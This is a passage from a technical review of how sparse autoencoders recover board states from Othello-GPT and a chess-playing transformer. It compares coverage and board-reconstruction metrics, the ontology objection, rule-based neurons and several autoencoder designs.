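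The amount of training data is harder to rule out. Huben's SAE was trained on 5.2 million different activations, from 52 positions in each of 100,000 games. One critic thought it was badly undertrained, because the four-pass run had done clearly better than the one-pass runs Huben used to choose his settings. The critic suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. Cao and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 300 million activations. The best dictionaries in their comparison, with 8,192 latents, get about three-quarters of the attainable score on a different test of single latents. They differ from Huben's SAE in size, design and data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters, but his low count clearly isn't a limit for SAEs in general.

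Tied weights may have limited the autoencoder, because an encoder with separate weights can reduce interference by pointing away from overlapping directions. Huben retrained with untied weights and found a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4.

The choice of layer made the largest difference. Huben found up to 30 well-detected facts at layer 3, compared with 9 at layer 6. The corrected figure of 33 includes the gain from untying the weights. Nearly all the new matches were in the ring around the centre or on the edge of the board. The ring of 20 squares between them had only one match at layer 3, and untying did not fill this gap. Edge squares are again easier because a disc on the edge can flip only along the edge.

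The accuracy of linear probes for the board generally rises with depth, and Cao and colleagues' probes reach 99.4 to 99.5 per cent at layers 5, 6 and 7 of the original model. Single latents therefore match squares best at layers where probes do somewhat worse. Another researcher, who trained SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents on the original model, also found that latents for single squares were more common in the middle layers and rare in later ones, where some latents covered several neighbouring squares. The researcher suggested that a model about to predict a move must compute which moves are legal, so the states of single squares matter less by then and probably take up less of the activation. A probe trained on labels can still find a direction that accounts for little of the variance, but giving that direction a latent does little to improve an SAE's reconstruction.

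### Does the model think in squares?

Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher, had the more basic objection that analysts cannot choose a model's ontology, the units in which it represents the world. People divide an Othello position into squares, but a model trained to predict legal moves may use other units, and an SAE that finds those units is working correctly. Bloom had expected latents for legal moves and saw no strong reason to expect latents that classify squares the way probes do.

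He also argued that an L1 penalty could keep squares from getting their own latents even if the model does use them, because it favours latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" over one for A, as on the idealised board. If so, small groups of latents should classify squares well where single latents fail. Huben agreed that this was plausible but had not tested it. Huben also had not measured how well the model plays when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, so the information about the board might also have been in the 17 per cent of variance that the SAE missed. Andrew Quaisley later reused Huben's methods and code with other ways of enforcing sparsity, and several did significantly better than L1, which suggests that the penalty was part of the problem.

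A related explanation came from a conversation with Logan Riggs, one of Cunningham's co-authors. Othello boards often contain long runs of discs of one colour, and an autoencoder may be penalised less for using one latent for a whole run than for using separate latents for its squares. If so, changing the training method would help little, but changing the games might help a lot. This explanation would predict a latent like the one for F2 to F6.

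On the question of ontology, Huben answered that he was interested in the possibility that a model might contain one set of units that people understand and another, alien set. An SAE could then produce many latents that look interpretable and still miss the human set. He meant his experiment as a single example showing that "a human-readable description exists" and "the SAE finds readable latents" do not together imply that the SAE finds that description. This is the practical worry for anyone who wants to use SAEs to check whether a model represents a particular thing, even if squares are not the model's only units.

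### Rules and patterns inside the model

Researchers don't need an SAE to study how far squares are the model's own units. In the summer of 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied how Othello-GPT computes the board and then the legal moves. They concluded that it probably uses many independent heuristics, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

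One neuron in layer 1, for example, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses this neuron when B4 is empty. The rule is crude because it also applies when the disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the wrong player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. It also applies only to these squares. Over layers 0 to 4, the readout for a square often rises and falls as such rules add up, and it settles around layer 5.

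The rules take combinations as input and give the state of single squares, which the model then combines again to predict moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. They scored neurons as detectors of these patterns with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the pattern is present when the neuron is on) and recall (how often the neuron is on when the pattern is present). In layers 4 to 6, about 75 per cent of the patterns had a neuron that detected either the pattern itself or a group of patterns for the same move, with an F1 above 0.99. Silencing such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move by 1.5 per cent on average and left other moves almost unchanged. Silencing them in layer 7 raised the move's probability by 15 per cent, so the neurons there suppress legal moves.

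Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond mainly to how far the game has progressed. Such responses could confound any count of latents. Squares fill up as the game goes on, so a latent that tracks only the move number would score above chance as a detector of empty squares.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended this work to every neuron in the network's MLPs (the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately). They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with up to four yes-or-no tests of what is on each square, which squares have just flipped and what the last move was. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of them.

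To test whether the trees describe what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns for each playable square that would each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They silenced the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 in positions where that pattern held and by 0.031 where only the other did. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move lost 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of the targeted positions and 0.8 per cent of the others. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but the model could still predict the move in most positions, presumably by other means.

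These results partly support Bloom. By layers 5 and 6 the model computes combinations, so some of the latents that Huben's test counted as failures may correspond to something the model computes. A complete dictionary for these layers would also have to be large. Giving each of the 192 facts about squares and the 1,036 patterns its own latent would take 1,228 latents, more than the 1,024 Huben had, although patterns that allow the same move could share one.

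The model still represents the squares linearly, and Singh and colleagues tested whether it stores a square's contents in more than one place. They trained a linear probe for each square at the end of layer 5, with an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. Three classes differ along only two independent directions, which span a plane. They removed the part of every activation that lies in this plane and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, the same as random guessing among three classes. Singh and colleagues infer that the linear representation of the board is unique. The figure is strangely low, since a probe that always chose a square's most common content ought to beat 33 per cent, unless the score weights the three contents equally. Taken at face value, it means that each square has its own plane in the residual stream and no second linear copy elsewhere.

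So an SAE at that layer has a definite target for each square, and Nanda and colleagues' interventions show that the model uses it. The ontology objection explains why a dictionary should contain other features besides those for squares, but not why the square features should be missing.

### More favourable readings

Other studies have reached more positive conclusions about SAEs on Othello, but their measurements can't show how many squares have a latent. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that their dictionaries contain all the types of feature that probes had found. Examples include latents for "F1 is the opponent's", "E2 is mine", "C3 is empty" and "B3 is a legal move". For each latent, they took the 2,048 positions that activated it most out of 1.2 million and looked at what those boards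 had in common. This shows that latents of each type exist, but they don't count the squares that have one. The method also provides little information about recall, because a latent's top examples can all share a fact about the board even if the latent is off in most positions where that fact holds.

The set-up differs from Huben's in several ways. The model has 6 layers, 1.2 million parameters and only 128 dimensions, too few for 192 perpendicular directions. He et al. trained separate SAEs, with untied weights and 1,024 latents, on the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of on the residual stream. A single layer's output may well be simpler than the accumulated residual stream, so single facts could be easier to find in it.

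Their dictionaries were not very sparse, as they acknowledge. About 75 per cent of the latents were dead, leaving roughly 256 live ones, and the L0 approached 128 in the late MLP layers. A dictionary that copies the activation, using two latents per dimension, would have about the same number of live latents and the same L0. The readable latents suggest that training found something better than a copy, but the near-perfect reconstruction is not evidence of that.

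Some latents in these dictionaries also represent combinations of squares. He and colleagues traced how the model works out part of a board, starting from the most active latent in the third attention layer on one example, which represented six squares at once. Three latents from the layer below, at three different moves, supplied some of the information: one for a disc from two moves earlier, one for a group of discs that had belonged to the other player on the previous turn, and one for two squares that were now "mine", including a disc just flipped. These three accounted for only a small part of the latent's activation, and most of the rest came from latents with similar meanings. In this example, the latents helped trace a computation even though they didn't each match a single square.

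Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, go further and argue that SAEs separate compositional features better than linear probes do. They retrained an Othello-GPT of the original size and trained SAEs on every layer with ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for the contents of some square and counted how often each square appeared. The SAE maps highlight corners and edges in layer 1, and the centre as well as the edges in layers 2 and 4. The probe maps look more diffuse, but they count neurons whose weights have a cosine above 0.2 to a probe direction. Because the two sets of maps measure different things, a difference between them is weak evidence about which method separates features better. The AUROC threshold of 0.7 is also low, only just above the 0.67 that an ideal latent for a pair of squares would score.

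Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which can no longer be flipped. They labelled 104,000 boards and found latents with an AUROC above 0.8, mostly in layers 2 to 4, though which latents and how many varied between the two seeds. The best two scored 0.95, both for corners. Under their definition any disc in a corner is stable, so a latent can detect a stable corner just by detecting that the corner is not empty, which is among the facts Huben's SAEs found most easily. One of the two latents also scored well for most of the other squares along the same edge. The labelling rule counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable one, so a latent that detects only the filled corner would also score fairly well on neighbouring edge squares. Du and colleagues suggest that their stability latents may reflect simpler arrangements of edges and corners.

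## Chess and Othello boards read from many latents at once

Huben's test counted a fact about the board as found only if one latent detected it well. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar test and added one that reads the board from all the latents together. They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT and to a similar chess model. In Othello, the best score for reading the board from all the latents was 0.95 out of 1, while the best average for single latents was 0.52. In chess, the scores were 0.85 and 0.48.

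### A chess model trained on human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer of the same size as Othello-GPT on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The model reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and predicts the next character. About 99.8 per cent of its moves are legal, though the paper also gives the figure as 99.6. Each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model isn't just repeating games it has seen.

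The model has to work out much of the board from the text, since "Nf3", for example, gives the square a knight moved to but not the one it came from. Karvonen trained linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes, for the six kinds of white piece, the six kinds of black piece and an empty square. The probes were most accurate after layer 6, at 99.1 per cent. On an untrained copy of the model they still reached 75 per cent, presumably because many squares are empty and many pieces have not moved. To test whether the model uses this representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41 to 90 per cent.

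Chess differs from Othello in two ways that matter for an SAE. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 possible facts, and a 512-dimensional residual stream cannot hold 768 perpendicular directions, so if each fact has its own direction, some must overlap. But a chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of these facts are true at once, whereas an Othello board fills up until nearly every square has a disc.

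### How the two scores work

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after layer 6. Their methods included Gated SAEs and p-annealing, which changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training.

They compared the latents with board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about the board that a program can check. The basic set has one property for each kind of piece on each square and none for empty squares, which gives 768 in chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 in Othello. For chess they added properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing its king.

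A latent has a numerical activation and a property is either true or false, so the comparison needs a threshold. For latent i and a threshold t between 0 and 0.9, define

φ_i,t(x) = 1 if f_i(x) > t · f_i^max, and 0 otherwise

where f_i^max is the highest activation of the latent in a large sample. At t = 0, the latent counts as on whenever it is active at all. Coverage is then

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F1(φ_i,t ; g)

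where G is the set of properties. For each property g, one finds the latent with the highest F1 score, and then averages these scores over all the properties. A coverage of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten thresholds and kept the best result, usually at a t of 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

Board reconstruction uses two sets of 1,000 games. On the first set, each latent receives a label for every property that holds at least 95 per cent of the time when the latent is on. A latent can have several labels or none. On the second set, one reads the board with the rule

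P_g(x) = 1 if any latent with the label g is on, and 0 otherwise

and computes the F1 score of the predicted board against the true one, averaged over positions. The rule requires high precision but not high recall, so a latent that is on in only a few of the positions where a knight stands on f3 still helps, provided that it is almost never on in other positions. The published formula picks the best threshold separately for each position, which would require knowing the true board. But Karvonen's blog post on the work, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, describes a single threshold for the whole score.

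The post also describes chess latent 172. When this latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 in 98 per cent of cases and a black bishop is on g4 in 79 per cent. When its activation is more than half its maximum, the bishop is on g4 in 98 per cent of cases. The latent therefore has a label for only the knight at a threshold of zero, and labels for both pieces at 0.5. A reader of the post suggested that the latent might represent a particular opening.

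The chess scores also exclude pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game one can guess where they are from the move number alone. This rule affects the scores a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues tested its effect with an SAE trained after layer 1, where linear probes find very little of the board. The SAE's board reconstruction score was 0.01 with the rule and 0.52 without it. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

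### What the dictionaries scored

The table lists the best scores Karvonen and colleagues obtained for pieces on squares. Each score is the maximum over many SAEs, so the best coverage and the best board reconstruction may come from different SAEs.

| | SAE on a randomly initialised model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
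| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random models have the same architecture and receive the same games, but they are untrained. SAEs trained on them recover almost none of the board, so the high board reconstruction scores depend on what the trained models have learned, not just on the move text or the freedom to choose among thousands of latents.

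An appendix table that breaks down the paper's chess results by type of property gives lower best scores for pieces on squares, 0.67 for board reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage. The paper does not explain why these scores are lower. The gap between reconstruction and coverage is large either way, but 0.85 may be optimistic for chess.

### Why single latents score about half

Latents for combinations would produce exactly this kind of gap. As an illustration, take two squares, A and B, whose contents are independent, with each square mine, yours or empty a third of the time. Suppose that the dictionary is a conjunction code with nine latents, one for each way to fill the pair. In 900 positions, A is mine 300 times. The latent for "A is mine and B is empty" is on in 100 of those positions and in none of the other 600. As a detector of "A is mine", it has a precision of 1 and a recall of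 ⅓, so

F1 = (2 × 1 × ⅓) / (1 + ⅓) = ½

The latents for "A is mine and B is mine" and "A is mine and B is yours" score the same, and the same is true of the other facts about the two squares, so coverage is 0.5. But all three latents have the label "A is mine", and one of them is on in each of the 300 positions where A is mine, so board reconstruction is perfect.

Karvonen and colleagues explain the gap in chess this way. They report many latents that are precise for a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Karvonen's post adds that strong chess players remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they think in familiar groups of pieces, and a model may do something similar.

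However, a coverage of about 0.5 does not prove that the latents are conjunctions. If "A is mine" holds in a third of positions, a latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of ⅓ for it. Its F1 is therefore also 0.5, although it contains no information about the board. In general, an always-on latent has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a property that holds in a share p of positions.

This baseline is substantial for Othello. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation code, note that the code leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and content. Coverage in Othello therefore cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667, and 0.52 is 78 per cent of that maximum. The probes' 0.99 is above the maximum, so it must come from a different calculation. An Othello board is on average a little over half full, so a typical square is "mine" in roughly 27 per cent of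 positions. An always-on latent would then have an average F1 of at most about 0.42, or 0.28 after the division by 192. The SAEs on the random model scored 0.27, so their single latents may have detected nothing about the discs.

On the same scale, a perfect part code would score 0.667, and pair latents like those in the example would score about 0.33. The trained model's score of 0.52 is about halfway between them. It could come from a mixture of latents for single squares and latents for combinations. It could also come from latents for pairs of neighbouring squares, which would have a recall above ⅓ because the squares' contents are correlated. The single latents are therefore better than they look in the table or than Huben's count of 33 facts out of 180 might suggest, although his dictionaries were much smaller and his threshold was strict.

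An always-on latent scores poorly in chess. At most 32 of the 768 properties are true in any position, so p is at most about 0.04 on average and the latent's average F1 is at most 0.08. A coverage of 0.48 therefore requires latents that actually detect properties. But the chess figures could be explained without conjunctions, because coverage weights every property equally, while board reconstruction depends on the pieces that actually appear. White knights are often on f3, for example, and black kings are almost never on a1. Suppose a dictionary has a perfect latent for each of the 369 most common properties and nothing for the other 399. Its coverage is 369/768, or 0.48. Its board reconstruction would be about 0.85 if the common properties made up 74 per cent of the pieces on the board, and they could easily make up more. This dictionary is a part code with the rare parts missing. The same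 explanation is much weaker for Othello, where most squares are mine or yours about equally often.

Telling these cases apart requires inspecting the latents. It would help to report precision and recall separately for the best latent of each property. A conjunction has high precision and low recall, an always-on latent has the reverse, and a missing part has no good detector. Low recall alone doesn't explain why the latent is off in some positions where square A is mine. If the latent stands for A and B together, its activation should depend on what is on B, whereas the misses of a noisy detector of A should be unrelated to any other square. The latent could also combine A with something that isn't on the board, such as the stage of the game.

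Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inspected a 6 × 6 Othello model in this way. For each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree that predicts when it is on from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the position and the recent moves. A latent that follows a single fact needs only one test, and deeper trees indicate dependence on several facts. In the SAE on the fifth of the model's six layers, where linear probes read the board best, the trees predicted 10 per cent of the 460 latents examined with an F1 above 0.99, and 59 per cent with an F1 above 0.90. Zhang also trained a dictionary to replace the same layer's MLP, and 74 per cent of its interpretable latents needed trees between five and ten tests deep. Only a few were as simple as "this square is the opponent's". This suggests that combinations are common in later layers. But Zhang trained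 the dictionaries to preserve the model's move predictions rather than reconstruct its activations, which may favour combinations that matter for legal moves. The proportions may therefore differ in Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries.

### Sparsity and dictionary size

Karvonen and colleagues plotted each SAE's loss recovered against its L0. As L0 rises from a low level, loss recovered increases quickly and then levels off at a bend called the elbow. In both games, coverage and board reconstruction were best near the elbow. Latents from this region were also the easiest to interpret when the researchers inspected them by hand.

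This pattern fits how the scores work. Well below the elbow, too few latents are active to account for all the pieces, and the reconstruction loses information the model needs. Well above it, latents tend to be active in more kinds of position, so fewer are precise enough to be labeled. The result supports the usual advice to choose an SAE near the elbow, and it agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding on artificial data that L0 can be too high as well as too low.

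SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, even though both sizes lay on the same curve of L0 against loss recovered. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary uses its extra latents for combinations. If it did only that, board reconstruction might improve, but single latents would not become better detectors of single pieces. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only one doubling in size, and because coverage picks the best latent for each property and a larger dictionary offers more to pick from.

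The scores are less useful for choosing between designs, at least in chess. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced an SAE that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and compared it with four other designs on the chess model. It did about as well as the others on both scores at an L0 of up to 150, and somewhat worse above that. According to the paper, 150 active latents is a lot for a model with 512 dimensions.

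Shrinkage seems to have little effect on either score. Karvonen and colleagues estimated that the SAEs' reconstructions were about 0.98 times the size of the original activations in chess and 0.80 times in Othello. The Othello SAEs therefore shrink activations much more, yet they reconstruct the board better. Each latent's thresholds are fractions of its own maximum, so shrinking all its activations by the same factor doesn't change the scores.

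### Pins, forks and other strategic facts

The parts of a chess position are pieces on squares. Strategic properties depend on several parts at once, and results for them are much more uneven. The table shows selected results from Karvonen and colleagues, with coverage on the random model for comparison.

| Property | Linear probe, F1 | Board reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
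| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

En passant is the clearest success. When a pawn advances two squares, an opposing pawn can sometimes capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. The situation is rare and depends on both the position of the pawns and the last move, but a single latent detects it with an F1 of 0.90. An SAE can evidently give a specific combination its own latent when computing that combination is useful to the model.

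The high score for the queen means much less, because the random model scores nearly as high. Most players keep their queen for much of the game, so a latent that is always on, or on until a late stage, would score highly.

Coverage can be misleading when read alone, as the property "can give check" shows. Its coverage of 0.54 is higher than the 0.48 for pieces on squares, but only slightly above the random model's 0.52. An always-on latent would also score 0.52 if a check were available in 35 per cent of positions. The board reconstruction score, which ignores latents with low precision, is only 0.27.

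A low score can also mean that the model doesn't represent the property, at least not linearly. The probes have an F1 below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 types of property in the full list, including pins and forks, and the same six have the lowest board reconstruction. Shi and colleagues point out that one has to check that a model represents a property before attributing a low score to the SAE. The probes are nearly perfect for pieces on squares, so a low score there can't be explained by the model failing to represent them.

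### What the reading rule rewards and ignores

Board reconstruction counts any latent that is precise enough, however narrow it is. Thousands of latents that each activate in a few types of position can score as well as one latent per fact, because the metric doesn't penalize using more latents. In principle, even a latent that activates only for one whole position would be labelled with every piece in it. Such latents can't account for much of the chess dictionaries' scores, because the test games are separate from those used for labelling and chess games soon diverge. But the score doesn't distinguish latents that represent one piece from latents that represent five pieces together.

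The rule can also miss information in the latents. It discards a latent with a precision of 0.94, and it can't combine two weak indications into a strong one, as a linear probe routinely does. Combining many latents can add errors, too. Suppose three latents for the same property are each on in 100 positions. All three are correct in the same 95 positions, and each is wrong in 5 positions where the other two are off. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but the rule makes 110 predictions, of which 95 are right, so its precision is 0.86.

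Karvonen and colleagues take the gap in chess between 0.85 for SAEs and 0.98 for linear probes as a sign that SAEs do not capture all the information in the model's representations. The gap could equally come from a weakness in the rule for reading boards from latents, and they acknowledge that a different way to recover boards may give qualitatively different results. A fairer comparison would train the same linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and on the original activation x. Equal accuracy would mean that the SAE had kept the board information and that only the simple reading rule had failed to recover it.

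Another limitation is that the reading rule needs labels, although the SAE learns without them. Finding out which latents indicate which pieces requires knowing the true board in 1,000 games. A high score also doesn't show that the dictionary captures how the facts fit together, since the rule will predict both a white knight and a black pawn on f3 if a latent for each is on.

Researchers also choose which board properties to test, and these may not match the model's own units. One chess latent is on when there is a knight on e7 and White is to move, or a knight on e2 and Black is to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. Their scores use only activations from just before White's moves, which avoids translating between White/Black and "mine"/"yours". In those positions the opponent is always Black,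 so the latent looks like a detector for a black knight on e7, and neither score can show that it also depends on whose turn it is.

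## Eight autoencoder designs compared on one Othello model

The best board scores so far came from four kinds of SAE, but several more kinds now exist. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with about 219 active at a time. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so dictionaries of the same size and similar sparsity can differ by a factor of two in how much of the board they reveal. The designs differ mainly in how they keep latents inactive, which also affects whether training favors latents for parts or for combinations.

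### A sharper penalty

The standard design uses the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation. Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which replaces it with

λ Σ_i f_i(x)^p

and lowers p during training. At p = 1, this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, f^p approaches 1 for every latent that is on, so the sum approaches a count of the active latents, which is L0. A low p from the start would be simpler, but the penalty is then no longer convex, and early runs tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, out of about 36,600, and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. Because f^p changes with p, they also kept adjusting λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stayed about the same.

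In theory, lowering p should make combinations more attractive, as a short calculation (not from the paper) shows. Suppose m perpendicular parts, each of strength 1, are active together. With a separate latent for each part, the total penalty is mλ for any p, because 1^p is 1. A single merged latent has an activation of √m, so its penalty is m^(p/2)·λ. For four parts, the penalty with separate latents is 4λ, while the penalty with a merged latent is 2λ at p = 1 and about 1.15λ at p = 0.2.

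Karvonen and colleagues found that p-annealing consistently gave higher coverage than a constant L1 penalty and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need more compute.

Reduced shrinkage is one likely reason. With λ = 0.2, the L1 penalty lowers a feature of strength 1 to 0.9, while the penalty with p = 0.2 lowers it only to about 0.98. That alone would not raise coverage, because coverage uses thresholds relative to each latent's own maximum. But the p = 0.2 penalty also removes weak activations. L1 lowers a feature of strength 0.3 to 0.2, whereas with p = 0.2 the loss is lower if the feature's latent is off. If many weak activations are interference from other features, removing them makes latents more precise. Gated SAEs also reduce shrinkage, by a different method, and their similar coverage fits this explanation.

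Timing may also matter, because the dictionary forms while p is still 1, and a latent that already represents one square may not easily switch to representing a combination, even if that would lower the loss. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The loss of an ideal code poorly predicted which training method would produce better single latents.

### Gates and fixed budgets

An L1 penalty affects two things at once: which latents are on, and how strongly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated them. Each latent in a Gated SAE has a gate and a magnitude:

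π(x) = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

f(x) = 1[π(x) > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The latent is on only if its gate value π is positive, in which case the magnitude sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. The rows of W_mag are rescaled copies of the rows of W_gate, so the design adds two parameters per latent.

The gate is a step function, which has no useful gradient, so training puts the L1 penalty on the positive part of π instead. A third term in the loss measures how well those positive parts alone can reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder. This forces the gates to respond to features that matter for the reconstruction. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for comparable reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also argue that scaling up shrunken activations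 after training cannot give the same benefit, because the L1 penalty may already have distorted the latents' directions.

But gating does not remove the incentive to merge parts. The positive parts of π must still reconstruct x under an L1 penalty, so the penalty for four parts is still 4 if they are separate and 2 if they are merged.

A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations and trains on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty in its loss. This avoids shrinkage, but every input gets the same number of latents, however simple it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, introduced an SAE that keeps the B × K largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated position can use more latents than a simple one. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK is equivalent to penalizing activity with a separate strength for each input,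 while BatchTopK uses one strength for the whole batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training, so that the result for one input does not depend on the others in its batch.

### Latents as points instead of directions

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every encoder suits some arrangements of features and misses others. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. In tests on clusters of points in a plane, both designs detected a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 on one that no line could separate. On five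 clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension.

Their own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype, which is a point w_i in activation space:

f(x) = sparsemax(−s‖x − w_i‖²)

Here s sets the scale. Sparsemax turns the list of scores into the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and prototypes much farther from x than the nearest ones get exactly zero. SpaDE penalises the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the squared distance between its prototype and x, which pulls active prototypes towards the data. An L1 penalty would have no effect, since the activations always add up to 1. In the plane, SpaDE's best latents detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. They also perfectly detected parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar.

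Linear probes read each square of an Othello board with over 99 per cent accuracy, so flat boundaries already separate the board's contents and the problem that SpaDE solves does not arise. Distance is also a poor measure for finding the separate facts that make up a position. On the idealised board of 64 perpendicular unit vectors, a prototype for one correct fact has a squared distance of at least 63 from the activation, while a prototype for a complete position with k wrong squares has a squared distance of 2k. A stored position with 31 wrong squares is therefore closer than any prototype for a single fact, so SpaDE's latents would probably represent kinds of position instead of squares. Hindupur and colleagues limited their study to features that exclude one another, whereas an Othello position makes 64 facts true at once. They also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised.

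### The comparison at matched sparsity

Cao and colleagues tested eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs: standard, p-annealed, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, SpaDE, Gated with p-annealing, and a version of SpaDE that uses angles instead of distances. At default settings, their L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so a direct comparison would not have separated the effects of design from those of sparsity. To choose a common sparsity level, they picked the best SAE of each design, weighting coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained equally, and averaged the L0 of these eight, which gave 219.16. They then took the SAE of each design with the L0 closest to that average, regardless of its scores. The final eight had L0 values from 184 to 260.

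The gap between 0.464 and 0.938 is too large to attribute to these remaining differences in L0 without strong evidence, but the design alone may not have produced it. Five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues' public release and were trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised ones. Cao and colleagues give the range without a table of scores by design. Such a table would be a weak basis for a ranking anyway, because there was only one SAE per design.

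An L0 of 219 is more than three times the 64 active latents that a part code needs. The target may be high partly because two of the four measures used to set it, loss recovered and variance explained, generally improve as more latents are active. At this L0, the SAEs could activate a latent for every square and about 155 others. Yet in Cao and colleagues' wider sweep, which covers L0 values up to 400, the highest coverage of any dictionary is only about 0.5, out of a possible 0.667.

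The L1 penalty cannot be the whole reason, because TopK and BatchTopK do not use one. On the idealised board, merging squares gives them no advantage once K reaches 64. But real activations also contain information about flipped discs and legal moves, which may use up the spare latents. An L0 that is too high can also produce mixed latents, as it did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. Training may also fail to find the parts.

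### Detecting illegal moves

Board scores cover one position at a time, but the rules of Othello restrict how one position can follow another. Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's activations reveal a broken rule. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and left the later moves unchanged. For comparison, they made copies in which the replacement move was legal.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the step length

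d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

where z_t is the activation after move t. The detector compares each step with the usual length at that point in a legal game, then compares the four steps starting at move t with the four before it. A sudden run of short steps counts as a sign of an illegal move. On raw activations, the AUROC was 0.68. When they measured the steps between lists of latent activations instead, several SAEs did better, and the Gated SAE did best at about 0.75. Comparing one legal replacement with another gave about 0.5, as it should.

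These scores are well above chance but too low for a reliable detector. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for raw activations, the detector also flagged 37 per cent of the legal replacements. The 0.75 is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best of eight SAEs using the same 500 games on which they reported its score.

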